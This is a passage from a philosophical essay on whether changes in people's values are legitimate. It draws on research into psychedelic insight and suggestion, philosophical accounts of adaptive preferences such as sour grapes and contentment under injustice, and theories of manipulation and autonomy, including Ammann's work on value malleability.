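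Dupuis denies that this is brainwashing, since Adrien doubted, thought of leaving and insisted on testing the claim. Dupuis argues that doubt helps drive this process, which he calls "experiential verification", by giving people a reason to take part in the next ritual. But a test supports a claim only if the result could have counted against it. The staff had told Adrien what he might see, and he then looked for it under a drug that probably made him more suggestible. If fear of the leader and a vision of driving out the demon are both signs of the demon, it is hard to think of an experience that would have counted against the diagnosis.

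Not everyone at Takiwasi was persuaded. One patient thought a companion's "entity" was probably a stomach bug. Adrien mainly acquired a belief about demons, although he also resolved to give up some practices. A setting could presumably pass on values in the same way, but his case doesn't establish that.

### Why the feeling of insight is not enough

Adrien trusted the diagnosis because he felt he had seen its truth himself. Psychologists have found that such a feeling can become attached to an unrelated claim. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed people statements with the last word scrambled, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". People had 15 seconds to solve the anagram. They then saw the whole sentence, rated its truth from 1 to 12, and reported whether they had experienced an "aha" moment.

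In the first sample, truth ratings for statements averaged 7.2 when people had an aha moment and 6.4 when they didn't, and a second sample gave almost the same result. In another experiment, people who waited ten seconds between solving the anagram and judging the statement gave an average rating of 6.0, compared with 6.9 for people who judged it straight away. The aha feeling apparently made a statement seem truer only if the two occurred together. The effect is small, and nobody in these experiments had taken a drug.

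An aha moment was a fairly good sign that people had found the right word. Judging from the averages for the first sample, they had one on about 62 per cent of the anagrams they solved and 21 per cent of those they didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 3. But "illusion" would be just as easy to unscramble if free will were real, so the feeling had a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about free will.

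Something similar could happen to Ben on the couch. If the drug produces a feeling of revelation, he may credit it to whatever he is thinking about at the time, such as a memory of a marsh or a comment the guide made that morning. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports that people can be led into false insights quite reliably, but that these feel weaker than true ones. Ben might try to use that difference to tell them apart, but it would be little help if the drug strengthened both kinds.

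Therapists already face this problem with memories. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* describes a woman with a scar on her hand who might suddenly "realise" that her mother, now dead, once put out a cigarette on it. The memory feels true, but it may not be. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* suggests it may be most practical to accept such experiences as "psychologically real", because they fill a gap in the person's understanding. That may be a kind way to treat a patient, but a false memory can be psychologically real too, so it doesn't help the woman decide whether to believe hers.

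### Psychedelics on the far right

If psychedelics revealed the same values to everyone, people who took them should tend to move in the same direction. But Pace and Devenot collect cases of people who took them and kept or acquired far-right views. The writer Ernst Jünger, who had been a German army officer in occupied France, took LSD with Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered its effects. Members of the Base, a neo-Nazi group, used LSD in a ritual in which they beheaded a stolen ram. The investigative outlet Bellingcat studied 75 neo-Nazis' online accounts of their conversion, and four said LSD played an important part. One of the four had been interested in Nazism since childhood and watched documentaries about Hitler while on the drug.

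Pace and Devenot conclude from such cases that psychedelics are "politically pluripotent", meaning that they amplify whatever politics a person's set and setting supply. The cases refute the idea that psychedelics always make people more liberal, but they can't rule out an average tendency, because nobody has counted the people who took LSD and gave up far-right views. The larger studies that found no clear change in authoritarian attitudes are better evidence about the average.

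Whether a change that sounds benign is actually good may depend on context. Pace and Devenot describe an experiment by Tong and colleagues, who found that people induced to feel grateful were more likely to obey an order to put worms through a grinder. If psilocybin makes people more grateful, as the 2018 Johns Hopkins trial suggests, it may also make some of them more obedient.

Kähönen acknowledges the far-right cases but replies that reduced self-concern may still be a common factor, which people interpret through their own worldview. For example, a man might forget himself in devotion to a xenophobic group. That is possible, but it undermines the third step of Kähönen's argument, because if unselfing can lead to selfless racism, it doesn't reliably lead people to what matters. Kähönen's better point against pure amplification is that some people change in ways that go against the values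 of those around them.

### One setting or several

If the setting determines the direction in which people's values change, convergence depends on whether they share a setting. Suppose each session moves a person halfway to the rating favoured in its setting, as in the loosened version of Ben's average. One retreat reveres nature and favours a rating of 10, while another celebrates farming and favours 0.

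| Where they go | Ben | Anna | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a session | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Both to the nature retreat | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Both to the farming retreat | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben to the farming retreat, Anna to the nature retreat | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Attending the same retreat halves the gap between them, but they vote to protect the wetland after one retreat and to drain it after the other. Attending different retreats moves them further apart. Since the drug is the same in every case, agreement among everyone who visits one retreat is weak evidence that they are right. In practice, the retreats would also attract different people, since Anna is unlikely to book the one about farming.

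Clinical trials mostly use similar rooms and playlists, which makes it hard to tell what context contributes, according to the scoping review of mystical-type experiences. Context may contribute a lot. *Psychedelic Therapies for Comorbid Major Depressive Disorder and Chronic Pain* mentions a study of six ayahuasca ceremonies in which the placebo and ayahuasca groups did not differ in how they rated their altered state of consciousness.

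*Mixed-methods analysis on psychedelic-augmented meditation experiences from a randomized controlled mindfulness retreat* reports a different result. It compared people who took DMT and harmine with people who took a placebo at the same retreat. The drug group's accounts concentrated on fewer themes but varied greatly within them. The researchers think the range of themes narrowed because the drugs' intense effects dominated what people talked about, not because their views converged.

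Researchers have not varied or measured these influences enough to support the argument. *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* cites a review that found only two psychedelic studies that measured expectation, each with a single question. *Caution before canonisation* calls for trials that can separate the drug's effects from those of context. It also describes a survey of 1,867 people in which a therapy-like context and supportive relationships affected how people fared after difficult experiences, but respondents reported from memory. Zeifman and colleagues warn that giving people psychedelics in an unsupportive setting may be unethical. Researchers could avoid this problem by varying what the guides value while keeping all of them equally supportive.

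### Letheby's defence and the value of a second opinion

Some philosophers worry that psychedelic therapy works by deceiving people. *Belief Now, True Belief Later* (Caporuscio, 2022) describes this "comforting delusion objection". Its supporters say patients feel better only because they come to believe in something like a divine consciousness, which probably doesn't exist if nature is all there is.

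The philosopher Chris Letheby replies that the benefits come mainly from unselfing. Kähönen explains that, in Letheby's view, psychedelics disrupt the brain's model of the self, which normally restricts what a person attends to. This could happen to someone who has no supernatural beliefs. Letheby also thinks that people can gain a deeper knowledge of facts they already knew, as when someone who has always known that she will die fully grasps it for the first time. However, Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, note that Letheby considers false beliefs a problem even if they make people happier.

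This kind of knowledge is hard to dismiss as suggestion. The woman will die whatever her guide thinks, and a person whose sense of self has dissolved for an hour knows that it can. Ben's conclusion that the wetland matters for its own sake is different, because he didn't already know it. He did know that draining the wetland would kill the frogs, and he might now grasp this vividly. But he might have grasped a farmer's debts just as vividly if he had spent the session thinking about them.

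Another proposal is to check insights afterwards with other people. Kähönen describes a "psychedelic apprenticeship" in which people receive guidance and examine together what they think they have learned. The woman with the scar could ask an older sibling or look for a hospital record. Metaphysical beliefs are harder to check because, as Jylkkä and colleagues point out, several theories may fit the same scientific facts, and values are at least as hard to check as metaphysical beliefs.

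It also matters who does the checking. Adrien received his diagnosis in a group discussion, which Takiwasi held after each ritual. Ben would do better to talk to people who weren't at his session, including a farmer. He would also have to keep caring about evidence. *Alternative beliefs in psychedelic drug users* (Lebedev, Acar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 392 people, is mildly reassuring about this. Psychedelic use was associated with more belief in secret organisations and hidden political motives, but not with preferring intuition to evidence. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether the drugs caused either result.

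### Observations that would tell them apart

A third possibility is that the drug, like the pill that makes counting grass delightful, makes almost anything seem precious without any help from a guide. The table shows what we should expect under each explanation.

| Test | Insight | Suggestion | Drug makes everything seem precious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides with opposed values run the sessions | Same change under both | Change follows the guide | Same change under both |
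| Some participants then visit a living marsh, others a disused gravel pit | They come to value the marsh more than the pit | They value whichever the guide praised | They value both |
| Researchers measure suggestibility beforehand | Suggestible people change no more than others | Suggestible people change more | Suggestible people change no more than others |
| Participants explain their new view to people who took nothing | They point out things that others can go and look at | They repeat the guide's reasons | They mostly describe how it felt |

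The test with opposed guides is the most obvious one, but only the visits and the explanations could distinguish insight from a drug effect that makes everything seem precious. If participants change in the same way under both guides, the cause might also be a shared expectation, since many people have heard that psychedelics make users love nature. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants beforehand how they expect to change, and ideally include some who expect the opposite.

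People could still have gained some insight even if the two guides produced different results. One guide may have drawn attention to real merits of the marsh, and the other to real needs of the farmers. To test this, researchers could give everyone a second session with the other guide. People who had simply followed the first guide should now follow the second, while those who had learned something from the first should still take it into account, even if the second guide showed them a reason to vote the other way.

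## Adaptive preferences

People can also stop wanting something because they can't have it. An adaptive preference is one that depends on which options are available, or seem to be. If one side of a dispute gives up hope and adopts the other's view, the two sides then agree, but perhaps without either having learned anything.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes. In La Fontaine's version, which Elster quotes, the fox says they are too green and fit only for louts. "Too green" is a false belief about the grapes that leaves the fox's values unchanged, since he would still want grapes he thought were ripe. "Fit only for louts" is closer to a change of values, because a fox who thinks grapes are vulgar will turn down ripe ones too. If he had lost interest without forming any opinion of the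 grapes, he would have made no mistake. La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining.

Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. Keeping the fox away from the grapes seems to deny him nothing he wants, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get them, so his lack of interest is a weak defense of the policy.

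Elster contrasts the fox with people who plan their own characters by recognising what they can't have and deliberately changing their wants to fit. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives the example of someone who is always very hungry and cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. Elster thinks this kind of planning is compatible with autonomy, or at least isn't bad in the way the fox's change is. He mentions two signs that usually distinguish planners from people like the fox. Planners tend to think better of what they can have, while the fox thinks worse of what he can't. People like the fox also tend to overshoot, as he would if he gave up all fruit because one trellis was too high.

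### Contentment under injustice

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He wrote about beggars without hope, dominated housewives and people long out of work, who learn to enjoy small mercies to get through the day. A government that measured only their satisfaction might conclude that they needed little help.

Martha Nussbaum's best-known example is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Women there did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum also met women in Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and didn't think this was bad, since they had never known anything else. Their contentment may have made their lives more bearable, but it doesn't show that the kiln's wages were fair or that the women in Andhra Pradesh didn't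 need teachers.

Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. A child who wants to fly like a bird is better off losing the wish. She thinks we need an account of what people are entitled to in order to explain why Jayamma's case is different. Hers is a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do things like stay healthy, get an education and plan one's life. A legal right to schooling isn't enough if the school is too far away or the teachers rarely turn up. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that the list contains things many women have not wanted for themselves.

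Sen's examples differ from Elster's because, as Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, the people Sen describes aren't obviously fooling themselves. Many know quite well that they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. So a theory about what is wrong with Elster's fox may not explain what is wrong in their case.

### What goes wrong

Colburn thinks that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because of how they are caused. On his view, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They aren't deciding for themselves if a preference's true explanation must stay hidden from them, because it would no longer explain the preference if they knew about it. The fox can't think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing it for that reason. But the woman with a taste for cheap food can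 say exactly where her taste came from and still keep it.

On this account, a cause that happens to go unnoticed does no harm. People rarely notice how they become hungry or sleepy, but noticing wouldn't make them less so. Colburn also denies that a change is always acceptable when it comes from a person's preferences about their own preferences. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she were more obedient. That wish may be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

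Colburn's test is harder to accept because hidden causes are not the only worry. Someone who cannot escape her circumstances might deliberately get rid of every wish they frustrate. She knows what she is doing and why, and on reflection she might approve of it. On Colburn's account, nothing is then wrong with her autonomy in this respect, although most people would find her situation at least as troubling as the fox's.

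Serene Khader, who writes about the ethics of development, considers what people prefer as well as how they came to prefer it. On her account, a person's preference is objectionably adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. This fits many political cases better. Begon gives the example of genital cutting. A woman may refuse it without thinking about it, and nobody finds her refusal suspect. Another may choose it after careful thought because she needs to marry and can't support herself otherwise, and her choice seems to call for some public concern. Khader's account can explain the difference, but somebody has to say what basic flourishing includes, and people who disagree about values may disagree about that too.

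Dale Dorsey thinks philosophers are wrong to focus on adaptation at all. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. The women in Andhra Pradesh suggest one reason to agree. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before giving up on them, the women may never have wanted electricity. Their contentment is a poor argument for leaving them without teachers, but the contentment of a woman who had never cared about schooling would be a poor argument too.

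*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner would distinguish them from irrational ones by the person's own appraisal of them. That seems sensible for someone who took up swimming because a bad knee stopped her running. It helps less with the wife Friedman describes, whose appraisal may have adapted along with her preferences.

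### Agreeing with someone who has given up

Suppose the council drains another piece of the wetland every year for ten years. Anna votes against it each time and loses, and eventually she stops caring. Her score on the ten-point scale falls from 8 to 2, which has been Ben's score all along. They now agree, and Ben can truthfully say that neither of them objects to draining the rest. But Anna stopped objecting because the council kept draining the wetland, so her indifference can't justify that policy, just as the fox's indifference to the grapes can't justify keeping them out of his reach.

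On Colburn's account, whether Anna has decided for herself depends largely on what she could admit to herself. If she says that the wetland was never much of a place, and believes this only because she lost, she hasn't decided for herself. If she says, "I was making myself miserable over something I couldn't change," that is character planning, and there may be nothing wrong with it. But it still gives Ben no reason to think that he was right about the wetland.

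On Khader's account, Anna's case is unobjectionable because people can flourish without caring about wetlands. It would be objectionable, though, if the women at Jayamma's kiln came to agree with the foreman that they didn't need promotion. If Dorsey is right, knowing that one side adapted doesn't settle whether the wetland is worth protecting or whether the kiln treats women fairly, so someone assessing either agreement should examine those questions directly.

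People with few options also have more to adapt to than people with many, so when they come to agree with better-off neighbours, the terms will probably suit the neighbours. Agreement between unequal groups may therefore need more scrutiny than agreement between equals, even if everyone is sincere.

### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

Critics can use the word "adaptive" to dismiss people whom others already seldom listen to. Begon describes growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people rate theirs, and sometimes higher. Many people without disabilities find this so surprising that researchers have named it the "disability paradox". A quick way to remove the paradox is to say that disabled people have adapted to a bad situation and that others needn't believe them.

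The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that dismissing disabled people's reports of happiness as adaptation often does them an injustice. Most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and she suspects that common sense about disability is no better. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) also argues that the same reasoning would let a sceptic tell a gay man he is happy only because he has adapted to being gay, and no report of happiness from him could count against this. If that reasoning is bad in his case, the mere possibility of adaptation can't be enough to discredit a disabled person's report either.

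Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, agrees with part of this. If a deaf woman says she is happy and values being deaf, others should generally believe her. If she has been deaf from birth and says she would have been no happier with hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has never had. A hearing man who is sure that deafness would make him less happy has the same difficulty. Marsh is most cautious about claims that disabled people in general are no worse off, because their testimony is mixed. In one study, 58 per cent of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but conscious, said they wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

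Rosa Terlazzo tries to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without insulting the people it is applied to. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) distinguishes two kinds of respect. Governments show "primary recognition respect" by letting people live by their own convictions, and "secondary recognition respect" by treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's list of capabilities secures the primary kind, because governments would offer the opportunities on it without forcing anyone to use them. But if a government declares that the list contains what makes a life truly human, it tells citizens who disagree that they are wrong about their own lives.

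Terlazzo considers a definition that would avoid much of this. A woman's lack of interest in schooling would count as adaptive only if she formed it while she had no real chance to attend. If she had a decent school nearby and decided against it, the state would have no grounds for objecting to her preference. The definition casts suspicion on the lack of a school more than on the woman's judgement. It may still wrongly count a preference as adaptive when someone never had a school, thought hard about education and would have turned it down anyway.

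Begon answers that people can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. Jayamma may be the best judge of whether she is happy but a poor judge of what the kiln owes her. Her preferences may also be a rational response to unjust circumstances, in which case her capacity to reason is not at fault. And almost everyone has some preferences whose real causes they don't know. This seems to me the best reply to the charge of disrespect, as long as those who call a person's preferences adaptive say which question they think the person is unreliable about.

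### Good for the later self

In 2018, Terlazzo applied the idea to transformative experiences. She argued that when such an experience leaves someone with adaptive preferences, the things they prefer can now be better for them than the alternatives. But the same preferences may be objectionable from the standpoint of the person's earlier self, who might have done better to undergo a different transformation.

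Suppose a girl of seventeen lives in a village where women marry young and don't study. She marries, and after ten years her friendships, skills and ambitions all belong to that life. Staying is now worth 8 to her, and leaving for university would be worth only 4. If she had gone to university at seventeen, she would have become a different person, with a life worth 9. So she is right to stay at twenty-seven, even though she would have done better to go at seventeen.

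In Harman's cases, parents who will be glad of a choice may still have chosen badly. Terlazzo adds that the later life may also be the best one now open to the person, and argues that this can hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. Besides getting what she wants, the woman may enjoy her home more than she would enjoy lectures, and may have close relationships there that would be valuable on almost any theory.

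The figures 8 and 9 belong to two very different people, so comparing them raises the same problem of matching scales as Pettigrew's calculation. If we can compare the two lives at all, Terlazzo's argument implies that nobody should force the woman to go to university at twenty-seven, but that her contentment is no reason to deny the next girl of seventeen the chance to go. If she and her mother-in-law now agree that girls don't need to study, their agreement may suit both their lives and still be a poor basis for deciding whether another girl should study.

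### A worker, a volunteer and a parent

Three cases make the accounts easier to compare. A worker applies for promotion, her firm turns her down, and a year later she no longer wants it. A volunteer cares less about worldly achievement after taking psilocybin, as the 10 mg group in the King's trial reported. A new parent who used to travel a lot now can't, and no longer misses it.

| | Worker | Volunteer | Parent |
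|---|---|---|---|
| Did an option close? | Yes, the firm closed it | No | Yes, mostly through the parent's own choice |
| Colburn: hidden cause | Objectionable if she thinks badly of the job only because of the refusal and couldn't admit it | Not a case of adaptation, though some other hidden cause may be at work | Fine if the parent can say "I can't go, and I've stopped minding" |
| Khader: basic flourishing | Objectionable if the refusal is part of serious deprivation and her new preference helps to keep her there | No objection if the volunteer can still live decently | No objection unless the parent has also given up something basic, such as health |
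| Dorsey: nothing peculiar to adaptation | The adaptation isn't itself a fault | The lack of adaptation doesn't show that the change is sound | The adaptation isn't itself a fault |

Colburn and Khader disagree most clearly about the worker. Suppose she has a comfortable office job and has persuaded herself that managers are all fools. This is objectionable on Colburn's account but not on Khader's, because the worker can flourish without managing anyone. Now suppose she works at Jayamma's kiln and says, "They'll never promote a woman, so I've stopped wanting it." She understands the cause of her preference, so it passes Colburn's test. It is still objectionable on Khader's account, because the worker is poor, her employer discriminates against her, and she would probably want the promotion if she had a fair chance.

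Ruling out adaptation does little to show that the volunteer's change in values is legitimate. Psilocybin doesn't close off any careers, so a volunteer whose prospects are unchanged isn't like the fox. But the volunteer may have absorbed a guide's view of ambition, or the drug may have altered how much achievement matters to them without teaching them anything about it. A volunteer whose career had already stalled would be harder to classify, because the session might have helped them accept an existing disappointment.

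The parent has probably both adapted and learned. Having a child taught them what it is like to love that child and also made long trips impractical. Either could explain why they no longer miss travel. By Terlazzo's argument, staying at home may now be better for the parent than a month abroad, even if their earlier self would have done better to become a parent with more room for travel, for example by sharing the childcare more equally.

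### Telling adaptation from learning

One way to separate the two is to compare people who lost an option with people who got it. Suppose that 60 in 100 refused applicants say a year later that the higher job isn't worth having. If only 10 in 100 of those who got the job agree, the refusal probably explains why most of the refused applicants think so. If 55 in 100 agree, the job may well be a bad one, and the refused applicants could be right even if they reached their opinion as the fox did about the grapes.

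This comparison has its own problems. The firm may have promoted the keenest people, so a researcher should ask everyone before the decision what they think of the job. Those who got the job may also have talked themselves into liking it. If so, they have adapted too, and their enthusiasm is no more reliable than the contempt of those who didn't get it.

Another test is to tell people the suspected cause of their change of view and see whether they can still give reasons for it. If the worker learns that refused applicants usually turn against the job, but can point to the long hours and the two managers who resigned last year, she has a better basis for her view than sour grapes. If she can't give any reasons but still doesn't want the job, she may just have lost interest, which isn't evidence that the job is bad.

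An investigator could also restore the option. If grandparents offer to take the baby for a fortnight and the parent books a flight that evening, the parent had stopped wanting to travel largely because they couldn't. If the parent stays at home, they may have learned what matters more to them, or they may only be out of the habit of travelling. People who have gone without something for long enough can turn it down when it becomes available. The women in Andhra Pradesh might not have sent their daughters to school in the first week after a teacher arrived. Researchers would have to leave the option open for a good while, and let people try it, before reading much into a refusal.

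## Manipulation, consent and control over one's own change

A firm that refuses someone a promotion usually isn't trying to change her values, but some people do try to change another person's values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann but can't persuade her, so he hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's priorities overnight and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows this has happened. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and could defend her way of life equally well.

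Most people would say that something is wrong in Beth's case but not in Ann's, although the two now have the same values. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) concludes from such "psychological twins" that a person's history matters as well as her present attitudes. Some philosophers reply that brainwashing must leave internal damage, such as an inability to question the new values. Weimer thinks the brainwashers could leave Beth's capacity for self-criticism intact and make hard work so central to her that she judges everything else by it.

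### Does history matter?

Harry Frankfurt thinks the origin of someone's values doesn't matter, at least for moral responsibility. In passages quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he holds that people are responsible for what they do if they want to do it, are wholeheartedly behind that desire, and have attitudes that fit together reasonably well. When someone meets these conditions, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Beth meets them. The view has some appeal, because nobody chooses all the causes of their character. Ann may owe her habits to a strict grandmother, and she would be surprised to hear that her devotion to philosophy isn't her own.

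Mele answers with a more disturbing case, which Cyr quotes at length in *Review of Alfred Mele’s Manipulated Agents*. Sally was a rather cruel teenager who worked hard to become kind, and succeeded. One night a team of psychologists erases her good values and implants others. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she sees no good reason to resist it, and she kills him that afternoon. That night the psychologists change her back. Sally meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet Mele thinks she isn't responsible for the killing. Cyr notes that most participants in studies of similar cases seem to agree.

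Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, sides with Frankfurt. In another of Mele's stories, brainwashing turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if this Beth injures someone out of malice, it is reasonable to blame her, because the malice is real whatever caused it. In his view, we blame people for how they weigh our interests against their own desires, and we don't need to know how they came to weigh them that way.

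Frankfurt and Talbert may well be right about responsibility, but the history of a change of values would still matter to whether the change was legitimate. Even if George's family can blame Sally, Sally can still blame the psychologists. The dean wronged Beth even if Beth deserves full credit for every paper she now writes.

John Christman argues that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how the desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) sets out Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of influences that inhibit it. Ann presumably meets these conditions, but Beth doesn't, because she would have resisted the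 brainwashing.

But a test based on resistance at the time has the same fault as a strict rule of prior endorsement, since the man who despises his neighbours' religion might resist learning to respect it. Christman later proposed asking whether the person would feel alienated from a value if she thought hard about how she had acquired it. Weimer objects that her present attitudes determine the answer, so Beth could learn all about the brainwashing and conclude that the dean had done her a favour.

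Mele's own condition is narrower. Roughly, people aren't responsible for an action if three things are true. First, they had long held values that ruled out even wanting to do it, and they were responsible for those values. Second, recent manipulation to which they didn't consent suddenly and radically changed those values. Third, the new values leave them no real alternative, or only alternatives that the manipulation supplied. Responsibility on this view doesn't require a good history, only the absence of this bad one. The condition covers Sally, but it is too narrow to test legitimacy, because people can reasonably complain about much milder influences.

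### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the wholesale reprogramming that Beth and Sally undergo "global manipulation" and contrasts it with everyday tactics such as nagging, guilt trips and exaggeration. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) also distinguishes such cases from the more common kind, in which someone deceives a person or plays on their emotions. If Anna manipulates Ben, she will probably use one of these everyday methods.

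Suppose she takes him to the wetland at dawn, in the one week of spring when cranes dance there. Everything he sees is real. She picked that week because she thought it would win him over, and she hasn't mentioned the family who badly need the land drained. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ on whether she has manipulated him.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, but Ben is awake and can think about the cranes for as long as he likes. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By that definition, Anna may be manipulating Ben if she conceals why she chose the week, but not if she tells him in the car. But the definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative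 even though people usually notice them. A still broader definition would count all non-rational influence as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would include graphic warnings about smoking that contain no new information, and invitations to imagine how an action would feel to its victim. Neither seems obviously manipulative, so the vividness of the cranes isn't enough to condemn the trip.

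Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that isn't very relevant to the choice. An accurate experience can therefore be a trick if it keeps Ben thinking about the cranes and not about the family. Whether it is a trick depends on how much attention the cranes deserve. Noggle holds that the influencer's own opinion settles this, so Anna isn't manipulating Ben as long as she sincerely thinks the cranes should decide the matter. On this view, a fanatic could use almost any experience to influence people without manipulating them. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, but then Anna and Ben can't tell whether she manipulated him until they agree on how much the cranes matter, which is what they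 disagree about.

Other accounts treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The trip to see the cranes involves no such pressure, unless Ben is afraid of upsetting Anna. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that trickery and pressure each cover only some of the clear cases, and proposes a single account of both.

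Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, defines manipulation as choosing a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see reasons. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, but doesn't care about the environment. Klenk thinks the politician manipulates the voters, even though they respond sensibly to the arguments.

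On this account, whether Anna is manipulating Ben depends on what she would have done if the trip hadn't shown him any reasons. She isn't manipulating him if she would have looked for something else that did, but she is if she would have been just as happy to use music and free drinks, provided they worked. In that case she is manipulating him even though the cranes do show him reasons. Klenk allows that feelings can help people respond to reasons, so the fact that Ben was moved doesn't count against the trip.

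This seems the most useful account for Ben's case, but it doesn't fully deal with Anna's silence about the family. She may sincerely want Ben to see reasons, but only her own reasons. A simple check is whether she would mind if he spent the next day with the family.

Anna can't defend choosing a good week just by replying that Ben has to see the wetland in some week or other. She needs a better defence, such as having told him what the place looks like in November. People defend nudges in a similar way when they say that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

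On Klenk's account, whether the trip is manipulative depends on Anna's reasons for arranging it. Ben would see the same cranes either way. If he finds out that she manipulated him, he has a complaint against her and a good reason to check what she left out, but he doesn't have to conclude that he learned nothing from seeing them.

### Control over the process

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, develops the argument of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* with two examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert a friend takes him to, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually appreciates jazz as deeply as his friend does. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that reveres it and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make all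 its members love it.

The result is the same, so Ammann locates the difference in the process. Daniel's change is legitimate because he largely determined its course and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that undermined her control.

Self-determination comes in degrees, and Ammann's third case falls in between. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a website starts recommending videos about it, and a few weeks later is obsessed and going to concerts. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for anything either, and the company's recommendations served its profits more than Finley's education. Such sites can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop and think. Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

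Ammann also thinks it can be wrong to prevent a legitimate change. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change their values would deprive them of some of their freedom to shape their own lives. Anyone who wants this freedom for themselves has reason to grant it to others. Extending an argument of Mill's, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. On this view, a council that forbade its members to visit the wetland in case they grew fond of it would wrong Ben, but Anna wouldn't wrong him merely by not inviting him.

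People can also prevent such changes without meaning to. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which people adopt a simple measure of something they care about and stop noticing what it leaves out. Schools that focus on grades, for example, may neglect curiosity. If the council rated every site by its number of visitors, the wetland would score zero, and Ben might never look at it closely enough to find out whether he cared about it.

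However, the criterion protects only the person whose values change. The gang recruit who teaches himself to be ruthless may be as much in control as Daniel, but the people he will hurt can still complain. Self-determination is therefore at most part of what makes a change legitimate.

### Giving up control

Some changes require people to give up control for a while. Someone crossing a rope bridge may not be able to stop halfway without getting hurt, and Ammann accepts that such examples have some force against her criterion. A psilocybin session also involves a temporary loss of control.

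Mele's example of Alice, which Weimer discusses, shows that a person can freely choose to acquire a desire and then have no control over whether she keeps it. Alice is an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and wants to end it, but she can't get rid of the desire for heroin.

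The person on the bridge gets control back on the other side, and Alice doesn't. This suggests a weaker requirement than being able to stop at every moment. People can agree to a limited period without control if they know roughly how long it will last and can afterwards examine the result and try to undo it.

As Weimer explains, Mele once proposed that someone who holds a desire autonomously must either be able to shed it or not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. Alice fails this requirement, but Beth meets it because she is happy with her new devotion to work and sees no reason to shed it. Checking whether people can shed a value therefore can't replace checking how they acquired it.

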